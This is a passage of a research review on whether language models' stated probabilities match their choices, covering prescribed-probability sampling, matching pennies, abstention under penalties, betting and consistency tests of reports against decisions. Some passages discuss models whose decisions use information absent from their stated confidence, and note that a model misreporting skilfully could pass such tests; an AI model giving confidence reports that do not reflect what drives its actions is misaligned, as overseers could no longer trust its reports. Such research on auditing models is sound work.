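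The cause is visible in the scores from which the software computes token probabilities. If the top token's score exceeds the next one's by g, sampling at temperature T makes the top token exp(g/T) times as likely. A 70/30 split needs a ratio of 7 to 3, so g/T has to be about 0.85. Jang and colleagues measured a gap of more than 14 on some tasks. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 14 makes the top token about 1.2 million times as likely as the next. At 2, the highest setting available, it is still about 1,100 times as likely. Reaching 70/30 would take a temperature of about 17. Models' output degrades at much lower temperatures. In Foster's letter task, a fifth of Gemma's replies were unusable at a temperature of 2.

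The training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot seems to cause much of the problem. Jang and colleagues studied OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released every stage of its training. They measured how far its choices were from the target on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. The distance was 0.24 for the raw model and rose at each of three later stages, to 0.44. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that the numbers models pick also became less evenly spread after this kind of training, in all 15 pairs of models compared. Jang and colleagues plausibly suggest that rewarding a single best answer encourages a model to repeat it.

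One exception is the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which came within two percentage points of a 70/30 target but missed the other four targets in the same test. Models also generally fail across a wider range of tasks. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) contains 448 sampling problems, such as drawing from a named distribution or shuffling a short list. A model passed a problem if a lenient statistical test could not distinguish 100 of its answers from true random samples. No model passed as many as 40%. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 passed about 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5%.

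A model can match a prescribed probability much better without any tool if its prompt gives it a procedure. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, told models to write a random string and compute their choice from it, for instance by adding up the character codes and taking a remainder. The sum combines the small amount of randomness in each character. The procedure reduced the mismatch with the target by 85% to 98% in five models when they chose between two options with unequal probabilities. The strings aren't perfectly random, and *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that repeated patterns in them bias the resulting choices.

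Training can also partly correct this fault. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, rewarded a small Qwen model for answers it gave too rarely and penalised those it gave too often. When told that a coin had a 0.5% chance of landing heads, the model gave "heads" a probability of 67.8% before training and 4.1% afterwards, which is still about eight times too high.

Models can act with a given probability, but they rarely do so by default. An auditor who reads "73%" therefore has little reason to expect the model to act with that probability, unless the model uses a random-number tool or a procedure like Misaki and Akiba's.

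### When models can see their earlier choices

A person asked to imitate coin flips tends to switch sides too often, and models do the same when they can see their earlier choices. Foster had each model make ten decisions in a row under the same probabilities, with its previous choices listed in the prompt. At 50%, five of the six models split their choices almost evenly, but they switched letters from one decision to the next 80% to 99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter. Fair coin flips would produce that split in about 12 of 48 sequences.

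When the prescribed probability was one third, Gemma and Qwen3.8 tended to choose the named letter a fixed number of times per sequence. Gemma chose it exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences, while random choice would do so in about 12. When the letters' probabilities were unequal, the other four models almost always kept choosing the likelier letter, even when they could see their earlier choices.

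Yang and Zhang saw a related pattern when they asked for two answers in a single reply. The first answer was almost always the more likely option, and the second was often the other one. In both experiments, the overall share came closer to the target, but the individual choices stayed predictable. That may be good enough for dividing work between two teams, but opponents would soon learn to predict the dives of a goalkeeper who alternated sides.

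### Working out a mix and then choosing one action

In these tasks the experimenter supplied the probability. A model might do better when it has worked out for itself why randomness is useful, so Foster also had the models play matching pennies. In this game two players, Row and Column, each choose one of two actions. Row earns more if the choices match, and Column earns more if they differ. Either player loses out by being predictable, so in equilibrium both choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the prizes.

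Foster raised one of Row's prizes to four or eight times the base amount. Row should still choose each action half the time, because Row's equilibrium probabilities depend only on Column's prizes. At eight times the base amount, the models chose the action with the large prize in at least 95% of their replies when they reasoned without a tool. People had done the same 96% of the time in an earlier experiment with this game.

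Foster read a sample of the models' reasoning. In all 48 sampled replies from Gemma, Qwen3.8 and Claude Haiku 5.5, the model worked out an equilibrium mix, nearly always correctly, and then argued for a single action. In some replies, the model chose an action because it had the larger probability, turning "choose Right 75% of the time" into "choose Right". In one reply, Gemma noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then wrote "But since I have to pick one," and chose an action.

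Choosing one action instead of randomizing can be reasonable here, because the prompt described a single game against a stranger, and a player whose opponent is in equilibrium earns the same from either action. It is a mistake only if the opponent can predict the choice, but an opponent who has studied the same model often can. Foster simulated opponents who learned from half of a model's replies and played against the other half. They earned 16% to 56% more than in equilibrium. The random-number tool reduced these gains, but some models seldom used it when the prizes were unequal. Gemma used it in only 7% of those decisions.

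When Row's two matching prizes were equal, Gemma, playing Row, chose the action listed first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. Foster listed one action first in half of the prompts and the other first in the rest, so each action's overall share was exactly 50%, the equilibrium rate.

### What a stated 70% can mean on a fixed prompt

A model can have an overall rate between 0 and 100% even if it always makes the same choice on any given prompt. The invented data below show two models, each run 100 times on each of ten prompts. One model makes a fixed choice on every prompt, and the other chooses at random.

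| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" in 100 runs, fixed choices | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| "Yes" in 100 runs, random choices | 68 | 76 | 71 | 63 | 73 | 70 | 66 | 77 | 69 | 67 | 700 |

Suppose both models say they are 70% likely to answer "yes". That figure is right for both models across all ten prompts. But if someone ran prompt 8 repeatedly, the figure would be about right for the model that chooses at random and 70 percentage points too high for the other, which would never answer "yes".

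For the model with fixed choices, a stated 70% can still be reasonable on a single prompt when it is unclear whether the prompt is one of the seven or one of the three. More thought should then move the number towards 0 or 100%. For the model that chooses at random, more thought would not help, because nobody could predict its individual answers.

A tester can distinguish the two models by running every prompt twice. The fixed model always repeats its answer, while the random one repeats it with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. Foster calculated this kind of agreement for models playing matching pennies. When those models reasoned without the tool, two replies to the same prompt agreed at least 90% of the time in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and prize for Row.

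Fixed choices also make precise measurement harder. Repeating a prompt adds no information, so each of the roughly 1,800 runs needed to tell 73% from 70% has to use a different prompt. The result depends heavily on which prompts the tester includes. Leaving out one of the three "no" prompts in the example raises the rate from 70% to 78%, although the model hasn't changed.

In survey simulations, much of the variation in a model's answers can come from the prompt. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer opinion questions as invented people. For 57% of person-question pairs, it gave the same answer in all 50 calls. Rewording the question, reordering the options and moving the description of the person made the answers vary much more and brought the overall results closer to those of real surveys. Changing only spaces, punctuation and the opening words had almost no effect.

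### Limits of the argument

A model doesn't always make the same choice when given the same prompt. Playing as Column in one version of matching pennies, GPT-6 Luna gave the same answer to the same prompt only 57% of the time, close to what a coin would give. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B refused 32% of harmful prompts in some runs but not in others, over 20 runs per prompt with different temperatures and random seeds. When choices vary like this, a stated 70% could be the correct rate for that one prompt, so a tester has to check each kind of behaviour before assuming that the model's choices are fixed.

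Failing to follow a prescribed probability also doesn't show that a model's forecast of its own behavior is wrong. Suppose someone tells a model to choose A with probability 70%, and asks in a separate conversation how often it would choose A under that instruction. If it answers "100%" and does always choose A, its forecast is correct even though it disobeyed the instruction. Foster, Yang and Zhang, and Jang and colleagues did not ask for such forecasts.

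A model's stated probabilities can be more accurate than its choices. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to estimate how the public would answer the survey questions, its estimates were about twice as close to the real results as the answers it gave while playing individual respondents (a distance of 0.22 versus 0.46).

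## Whether stated confidence governs choices when errors are costly

A model that can't choose at random with a given probability could still act sensibly on its confidence, because deciding whether to answer a question doesn't require randomness. It only requires weighing the chance of being right against the consequences of being wrong. Researchers have tested this by asking models for a probability and then having them answer or abstain, accept or decline a job, or place a bet.

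### How the penalty sets the threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and abstaining earns nothing. If the chance of being right is c, answering earns on average

c − (1 − c)λ = c(1 + λ) − λ

Answering earns more than zero points on average only if c is above λ/(1 + λ), so this is the decision threshold. With 80% confidence and λ = 1, answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average, so the model should answer. If λ is 10 instead, answering earns 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so it should abstain.

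| Penalty λ | Threshold | Average score if 80% sure | If 90% sure | If 95% sure | If 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 90.9% | −1.20 | −0.10 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 19 | 95% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 99.01% | −19.20 | −9.10 | −4.05 | −0.01 |

At the higher penalties, the right choice can depend on whether a model states 90, 95, 99 or 100%, and models' stated probabilities cluster in this range. If a model states whole percentages, it should answer at λ = 100 only when it states 100%. In Dai and Wang's experiment, GPT-5.2 was right only 85% of the time when it stated 95%. At λ = 10, a user who trusted that 95% would expect to gain 0.45 points per answer but would lose 0.65 on average.

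*BAS* (2026) uses such decisions to score stated confidence. It applies a stated confidence s to every threshold t between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t) so that t is the correct threshold, and averages the points. A right answer then earns s, and a wrong one earns s + ln(1 − s), which falls without limit as s approaches 1. If the true chance is 95%, stating 99% lowers the expected score by 0.04. The same mistake adds only 0.0016 to the expected Brier score.

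### Raising the penalty barely changes what models do

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models this scoring rule with penalties from 0.1 to 100. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The prompt listed the points for each outcome, and the models could either answer with a numerical confidence or reply "ABSTAIN". The prompt didn't include the threshold, so the models would have had to work it out.

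The models kept answering almost every question, even at penalties where they should have abstained on most of the hard ones. Their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty, which is correct because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. Wang and colleagues then instructed the models to use this confidence to decide whether to answer, and to abstain if it wasn't high enough, but this made almost no difference.

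They also calculated what would have happened if a simple program had applied the threshold to each stated confidence. The table gives results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Scores are divided by 1 + λ to make them comparable across penalties, and a model that always abstained would score 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Choices that fit the stated confidence | Score from the model's own choices | Score with the threshold applied from outside |
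|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.50 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 0.73 | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 0.58 | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 0.48 | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 0.47 | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | 0.82 | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The outside threshold raised the scores of all ten models, by 0.31 to 0.69. Wang and colleagues conclude that the stated confidence was often useful and that the models failed to use it. I think this overstates how useful the numbers were on this exam. All ten models still scored below zero with the threshold applied, so a program that always abstained would have done better. GPT-5 nano gained the most, largely because its stated confidence was so low that the program rejected nearly all of its answers. On GPQA Diamond, where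 the models were better calibrated, the outside threshold raised three of the ten slightly above zero at high penalties.

Choices that fit the stated confidence aren't necessarily good ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest share of fitting choices because it was nearly always very sure and nearly always answered, but it had the worst score with the outside threshold. GPT-5 nano, by contrast, was underconfident on the school mathematics problems, stating 81% on average but getting roughly 97% right. At high penalties, only 2% of its choices fitted its stated confidence, yet its choices overall scored slightly better than the outside threshold did (0.005 against 0.002).

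The prompt may also have weakened the link between stated confidence and the choice to answer. It told models to "provide your best answer" and then state their confidence. As a result, many of them probably decided to answer before they wrote the number.

### Contracts worth a dollar

Barkan and colleagues found a much closer link between stated probabilities and choices. They offered each model a sequence of nine contracts to write short programs. A correct program earned $1 and a faulty one cost $1, so accepting a contract raised expected profit only if the chance of success was above 50%. In a single reply, the model stated its chance of success and then wrote "YES" or "NO" to accept or decline. It learned the result of each contract it accepted, and the full history stayed in the conversation.

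The contracts were chosen so that the model could complete half of them. Accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average, and perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract. Each model went through 512 sequences.

GPT-4.1 accepted nearly as many contracts at the end as at the start, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, and its profit rose. It had begun to decline the contracts it rated lowest, which it was more likely to fail. It was no better at telling which programs it could write, and its stated chance of success fell much less than its acceptance rate. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, but every model still overestimated its success after nine rounds of feedback.

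To test whether the choices followed the stated probabilities, Barkan and colleagues grouped the contracts by how much money the model had at the time. For each group, they found the cutoff in stated probability that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These cutoffs correctly classified nearly all decisions. They concluded that the models were approximately rational given their stated chances of success, which would mean the poor profits came from overconfidence.

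A high score on this test is weaker evidence of rationality for a model that accepts most contracts. A model that accepted 95% of them would score at least 95% whatever probabilities it stated, because a cutoff of zero classifies every acceptance correctly. The result is stronger evidence for a model like Sonnet 3.5, which declined about half of its contracts.

A second test asked whether the choices were those of someone who prefers more money to less. If u(w) is the value the model places on having w dollars and p is its cutoff, then at the cutoff accepting and declining are equally good:

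p·u(w + 1) + (1 − p)·u(w − 1) = u(w)

Rearranging gives

u(w + 1) − u(w) = [(1 − p)/p] × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

The factor (1 − p)/p is positive for any cutoff p between 0 and 1, so if one extra dollar has positive value, every extra dollar does, and the test could not have failed.

The formula also makes the models look very cautious. A model with a cutoff of 80% would value each extra dollar at a quarter of the one before, which is hard to believe when only single dollars are at stake. Barkan and colleagues interpret the high cutoffs as risk aversion. But their prompt told models to decline contracts they weren't confident about, and said that past failures meant they had been overconfident. A model could follow that advice by still stating inflated probabilities but requiring a higher probability before it accepted a contract. Someone who read only the stated probabilities would then miss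 most of what the model had learned from its failures.

The close fit also doesn't prove that the number caused the choice. Both could come from an inclination to take the job that the model already had when it wrote the number. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer, report their confidence, and then commit to the answer or withdraw it. Reported confidence was a better predictor of whether the model would commit than of whether it was right.

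### Betting against their own forecasts

A model's stated probability often conflicts with its choice when the two come from separate conversations. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for the probability of events in 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would reach $100 billion in revenue in 2027. In another conversation, they showed the model the current market probability, gave it $100, and asked it to bet.

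If a model believes that an event has probability q and the market puts it at m, "yes" is a bargain whenever q is above m. A bettor who wants the highest average winnings should then stake everything on it. One who wants to maximise the average logarithm of their wealth, and so avoids large losses, should stake the fraction

(q − m)/(1 − m)

With a belief of 55.4% and a market price of 45.4%, this gives 18.3% of the money.

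In a simple case, where the market gave heads a 25% or 75% chance for a fair coin, six of the seven models always bet on the right side, and GPT-4o and both Gemini 2.5 models also always bet the ideal amount. On the Metaculus questions, however, no model followed its own forecast in choosing a side more than 79% of the time, whichever way the researchers measured its confidence. The GPT models bet on the wrong side more often than not. When asked to maximise the logarithm of their wealth, most models made bets that were further from the ideal than betting nothing would have been.

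Since random betting would be right about half the time, the GPT models' results suggest a systematic mistake. They may have bet on the outcome they thought more likely instead of the one the market had underpriced. A model that gives an event a 60% chance when the market gives it 70% should bet on "no", even though it expects "yes". The coin toss would not reveal this mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely. Pal and colleagues did not test this explanation.

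Some of the mismatch may also come from the model changing its estimate. The betting prompt told the model to form its own estimate after seeing the market price, but the researchers compared the bet with the estimate from the earlier conversation. If the market stood at 46%, a model whose estimate moved from 48% to 44% would switch sides, and its bet would be consistent with its latest estimate. Someone relying on the earlier estimate would still predict the wrong bet.

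Pal and colleagues found a milder mismatch when they gave models a reliable search tool for 400 trivia questions and told them to use it only if unsure. Models generally searched more when they were less confident, but Mistral's stated confidence was almost unrelated to whether it searched. Across the seven models and all the experiments, better-calibrated models made only slightly more consistent choices (an average correlation of 0.17). Seven models are too few to show how strong this relation is, but good calibration clearly doesn't guarantee consistent choices.

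*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), a later test with newer models and real odds, also found that betting returns depend on more than forecasting. Its four models mostly picked the same winners over 104 matches, but their returns ranged from a loss of 18.1% for Claude to a gain of 10.3% for Grok, because they differed in how much they staked and how well they allowed for the odds. Betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have made $1,041, more than any of the models made. The returns come from one tournament in which favourites did unusually well, so they are a poor basis for ranking the models.

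### Why some choices follow the number and others don't

To decide sensibly whether to answer, a model must be more likely to answer when its confidence is higher, and it must require more confidence when errors carry a larger penalty. Barkan and colleagues tested only the first requirement, because they kept the stakes fixed. A model that answered whenever it stated at least 60% confidence, whatever the penalty, would pass their test perfectly. But with a penalty of λ = 10, Wang and colleagues would count every answer it gave at 60% to 90% confidence as a mistake.

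The two results are therefore compatible, and other work supports the distinction. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that, in a test without a stated penalty, confidence predicts when models abstain and helps cause them to do so. The weakness seems to be in how models adjust their confidence cutoff for abstaining to the size of the penalty.

Models also have different default behaviours in different settings. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, found that most popular benchmarks give abstention no more credit than a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. A developer who selects models by these scores will favour ones that guess. An exam question is likely to prompt a guess, whereas declining is an ordinary reply to a contract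 offer that asks for "YES" or "NO".

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. Their rule gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and t for abstaining, so it rewards abstention instead of penalizing errors. The model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above t, so t = 0.75 sets the same threshold as a penalty of λ = 3.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) reports that the four leading models in the case study, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, abstained more as the threshold t rose. When t was 0.75 or 0.9, all four still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. They may have responded more to the threshold than the models in RiskEval, Wang and colleagues' test, because they were stronger or because the prompt stated it directly.

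Where the number appears could also matter. It came just before the choice in the contract experiment, probably after it in many RiskEval replies, and in a separate conversation in the betting experiment. The number and the choice agreed most closely in the contract experiment. None of these experiments varied the position alone, but Moon cites earlier experiments in which models chose better when they answered, estimated their confidence and calculated the expected score in separate steps.

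### Responding to the wording instead of the stakes

A brief search found no study that repeated RiskEval, the contracts or the Metaculus bets with the leading models of late 2026. In the newest test of stated thresholds, from November, Moon gave 12 versions of four small open models 500 short factual questions with Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%.

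With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. There was little room for an increase, since the models already abstained on 93% of the questions at the lower threshold. But without the line, raising the threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. Permission to abstain, with no threshold, produced an abstention rate of 55%. An evaluator who saw only the jump from 20% to 91% might conclude that the models were responding to the stakes.

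Abstaining every time could be rational for a model that thinks it is always likely to be wrong. Moon therefore supplied the probability that the model's answer was correct. The prompt gave the model its earlier answer, this probability and the scoring rule, and asked whether to submit the answer. Moon's measure of the response to the threshold is 0 for a model that ignores it and 1 for one that follows it exactly. The average was 0.037, and it rose to 0.182 when the prompt left out the question and answer and gave only the numbers.

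Some larger models did better on this test of applying a threshold to a given probability, but they evidently made little use of the skill when answering real questions. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, yet raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention on their own answers by only about three points.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) had more success with a prompt that asked the model for its confidence, stated the payoffs and added principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and abstaining earned 0.4, so answering had the higher expected score only when the chance of being right was above 70%. On questions about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the time without the prompt and 56% with it, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%.

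Under the announced payoffs, that improvement raised its average score from about −0.05 to 0.34, still below the 0.40 it would have earned by always abstaining. Zong and colleagues found that the reward for abstaining affected the models' choices more than any other part of the prompt. Moon suggests that whether abstention earns any reward matters much more than how large the reward is.

### Taking the decision away from the model

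A developer can avoid the problem by applying the threshold in ordinary software, which guarantees that a higher threshold never leads to more answers. The quality of the decisions then depends on the stated confidence. When Zong and colleagues ranked GPT-5 mini's answers by stated confidence and kept the top 56%, 32% of those answers were wrong, compared with 36% when the model itself chose which 56% to answer. The other two models they tested did better when they made their own choices under the full prompt.

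Moon tried an outside threshold with a different measure of confidence, the probability the model assigns to its answer being correct. After Moon corrected these probabilities using graded answers to the same kind of questions, the method answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. It clearly beat the "I abstain" prompt at 50%, but at 75% the difference was too small to be sure of. When Moon made the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another with more obscure facts, the method answered too often and scored worse at 75% than always abstaining. A firm would therefore need graded examples from its own kind of work to make the correction.

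Others are trying to train models to follow the threshold. When the requested threshold is 85%, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a reward of 0.15 for a right answer and −0.85 for a wrong one. It notes that this doesn't ensure that the model knows its chance of success. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), an earlier attempt varied the threshold during training, but the rate of false answers was largely the same across thresholds. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a reward for using fine-grained confidence values, because models otherwise use a few coarse ones.

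Moon also trained a small model, OLMo 3 7B, on prompts with thresholds of 50% and 90%. It then answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds did better, answering 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. Yet both versions stopped being cautious when Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words." At a threshold of 75%, the share of questions the first version answered rose from 1% to more than 90%.

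## Statistical tests of whether reports and decisions fit one belief

RiskEval and the contract experiment compared models' choices with payoffs the researchers had set. A mismatch in such a test could mean either that the stated probability has no influence on the choice or that the model values something other than the points, such as providing an answer. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a design that assumes nothing about the model's preferences. They collect a stated probability in one conversation and a decision about the same case in another, and then test whether a single belief could have produced both.

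### Sufficiency and monotonicity

Suppose a model assesses patients for a disease. Let θ be 1 if a patient has it and 0 if not, let p be the model's stated probability, and let a be its decision. If p is the belief behind the decision, then

P(θ = 1 | p, a) = P(θ = 1 | p)

Someone who already knows the stated probability should learn nothing more about the patient's health from the decision. Yamin and colleagues call this condition sufficiency. It holds because facts about the patient can affect the decision only by changing the belief. Once the belief is fixed, any remaining variation in the decision is random and unrelated to the disease.

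In an invented example that violates sufficiency, a model writes "30%" for each of 100 patients:

| Model's decision | Patients | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose the disease | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Rule it out | 60 | 6 (10%) |

The stated probability is perfectly calibrated, since 30 of the 100 patients are ill. But only the decisions separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones, so they must use information that the stated probability leaves out.

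A model that wrote random numbers and made random decisions would pass this test. Yamin and colleagues therefore also require the stated probability to be action-guiding. With two possible decisions, the model must diagnose the disease more often as p rises. With three or more, let qₐ(p) be how often the model chooses a at stated probability p, and let dₐ be how much more valuable that decision is for a sick patient than for a healthy one. The sum

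Σₐ qₐ(p) × dₐ

must then never fall as p rises. The tester doesn't know the values dₐ, so the model passes if any set of them fits (other than one in which they are all equal).

Yamin and colleagues prove that no further test of this kind is possible without assumptions about preferences. If a model meets both conditions, a roughly rational decision-maker who holds the stated belief could have produced the same data. This does not prove that the model holds the belief, and a model that misreported skilfully could also pass.

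A model can also fail the test without holding an unstated belief. Suppose it has a policy of screening older patients more readily, and its stated probabilities understate their risk. An observer could then learn something about the disease from its decisions that is missing from its stated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues count this as a failure because an outside observer can't distinguish such a policy from an unstated belief.

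### Results in four medical settings

The tests covered GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The settings were structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The first two used real patient data, and the others used probability models built by a specialist. Each setting had 200 cases with five repetitions, and the language model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

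Yamin and colleagues measured how far the models fell short of sufficiency by predicting the disease from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the decision together. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the mean squared error. A negative figure means the predictions got worse.

| Setting | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
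|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4% | 9.9% | 22.4% | 14.6% |
| Infant crying | 6.3% | 6.9% | −3.5% | 11.1% |
| Fever | −0.1% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 30.1% |
| Average | 6.2% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 15.2% |

A separate statistical test rejected sufficiency in all 16 combinations, but Yamin and colleagues describe the violations as small for the strongest models. They are small on average, but not for heart disease. Even a 5% reduction in error can correspond to a substantial difference between patients. In the invented example, knowing the decision lowers the error from 0.21 to 0.15, or by 29%. If it lowered the error by only 5%, with the same number of patients in each group, about 43% of those diagnosed and 22% of those ruled out would have the disease. A reader who saw "30%" for all of them would miss this difference of 21 percentage points.

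The model may lose some of the missing information when it writes the number. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, answers to the same question had a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points, so two answers would typically differ by about 10 points. If the underlying belief is stable but the reports are noisy, sufficiency would fail, because the decision would give more information about the belief than the report alone.

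But noise is unlikely to explain the heart disease result. GPT-5's answers there had a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points. Suppose that its belief was stable and accurate, that it diagnosed the disease whenever the belief exceeded 30%, and that only the written number was noisy. Among patients for whom it stated 30%, knowing the decision would then reduce the error by about 1%, far less than the measured 9.9%.

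Monotonicity mostly held when Yamin and colleagues sorted the stated probabilities into five groups. Decisions clearly shifted in the right direction in nine of the 16 combinations, six gave no clear result, and Llama's decisions about fever shifted slightly the wrong way. None of the four models showed a clear shift on diabetes. This may be because they rarely changed their decision there, which would also explain why the decision added so little information for three of them. With only five groups, the test can't show whether a model acts differently at 73% than at 70%.

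### One belief behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat every answer, including the stated probability, as an imperfect sign of a belief that nobody observes directly. If the model acts as though it has such a belief, an observer should be able to infer the belief from some answers and use it to predict the others.

They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment had produced the higher average result. For each case, they put 16 prompts to the model in separate conversations:

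- three asked how likely the event was, as a number, as one of five ranges and in words from "very unlikely" to "very likely"
- one asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient
- twelve asked for a decision under stated conditions, with four versions each of a probability threshold, a pair of costs and a bet

Smolin and Wilder matched the last twelve so that the same belief should lead to the same choice:

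| Threshold version: act if the probability is at least | Cost version: a missed case costs, relative to a false alarm | Bet version: win if the event is true, against a loss of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 times as much | 2 points |
| 20% | 4 times as much | 4 points |
| 10% | 9 times as much | 9 points |
| 5% | 19 times as much | 19 points |

For a case with belief z, their statistical model gives the probability P of choosing to act as

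ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β × ln(z / (1 − z))

They estimate α and β separately for each prompt and require β to be positive, so that a higher belief always makes acting more likely. Together, α and β determine the switching point, which is the belief at which the model is equally likely to act or not. β also determines how sharply the model's behaviour changes around that point. If the switching point is 20% and the belief is 33.3%, the model acts 67% of the time when β is 1 and 97% of the time when β is 5. The stated number varies randomly around z.

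Smolin and Wilder then inferred the hidden quantity z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions with a concordance index, a version of AUROC that also works for outcomes with more than two values. The most capable language models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, while the weaker ones scored much lower. Adding a second hidden quantity to the statistical model made almost no difference.

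A single stated probability predicted nearly as well as all the other answers combined. In the best models, it recovered over 90% of the full inferred belief's predictive advantage over chance. If the full belief had a concordance of 0.90, where chance is 0.50, the single number would reach at least 0.86. This is the strongest evidence so far that stated probabilities are connected to decisions models make elsewhere.

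The best models also came close to following the instructed thresholds, whichever version of the decision they were given. In weaker models, the switching point depended on the wording, and they often required a higher belief to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but don't convert them reliably into probabilities. A weaker model's stated probabilities might then still rank cases usefully, even if comparing a stated 30% with a threshold of 20% gives the wrong prediction of its decision.

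These results look much better than RiskEval's, but the two tests hardly overlap. Smolin and Wilder's highest threshold was 33.3%, whereas RiskEval's larger penalties required confidence above 90%. The newer experiment also concerned facts about a patient, a player or a study rather than whether the model's own answer was right. It can't show whether 73% and 70% lead to different choices, because none of its thresholds was near those values.

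Part of the agreement has another possible explanation. Almost any competent model will probably give an elderly patient with high blood pressure a high number and recommend screening, so the inferred belief might largely measure how risky the case looks to anyone. Blandfort and Pawar checked for this kind of effect by comparing each model with the others, but Smolin and Wilder's main analysis has no such comparison.

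### How much the number depends on the reasoning

Smolin and Wilder partly addressed that objection with a second experiment that held the case fixed. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case without giving a final probability. They sampled five pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each piece.

About half of the variance in the numbers the model stated for the same case came from differences in the reasoning it wrote beforehand. It might focus on a patient's age in one run and on the lack of diabetes in another, and the number it then states reflects that difference.

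A related test used 20 pieces of reasoning per case to check whether a number also predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning. It generally did, sometimes by a wide margin. Since the patient was the same, this advantage can't come from some patients looking riskier than others. A number from a different run still had some predictive value, so the runs seem to share a general view of the case but differ in the details.

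Variation between a model's answers weakens the case for relying on the second digit of a single answer. Suppose that a model's answers to one question have a standard deviation of 9 points, about what Yamin and colleagues measured for GPT-5, and that half of the variance comes from differences in the reasoning. Averaging a thousand answers given after the same reasoning would still leave an error of about 6 points relative to the model's average answer. Reducing that error to 1 point would take about 80 runs with new reasoning each time. The average would then be precise, but it could still be far from the true probability.

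False precision is probably worst for probabilities well away from 0% and 100%, such as 73%. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) had models judge the same event repeatedly. The models' answers varied most in the middle of the scale and least near the ends, as people's do.

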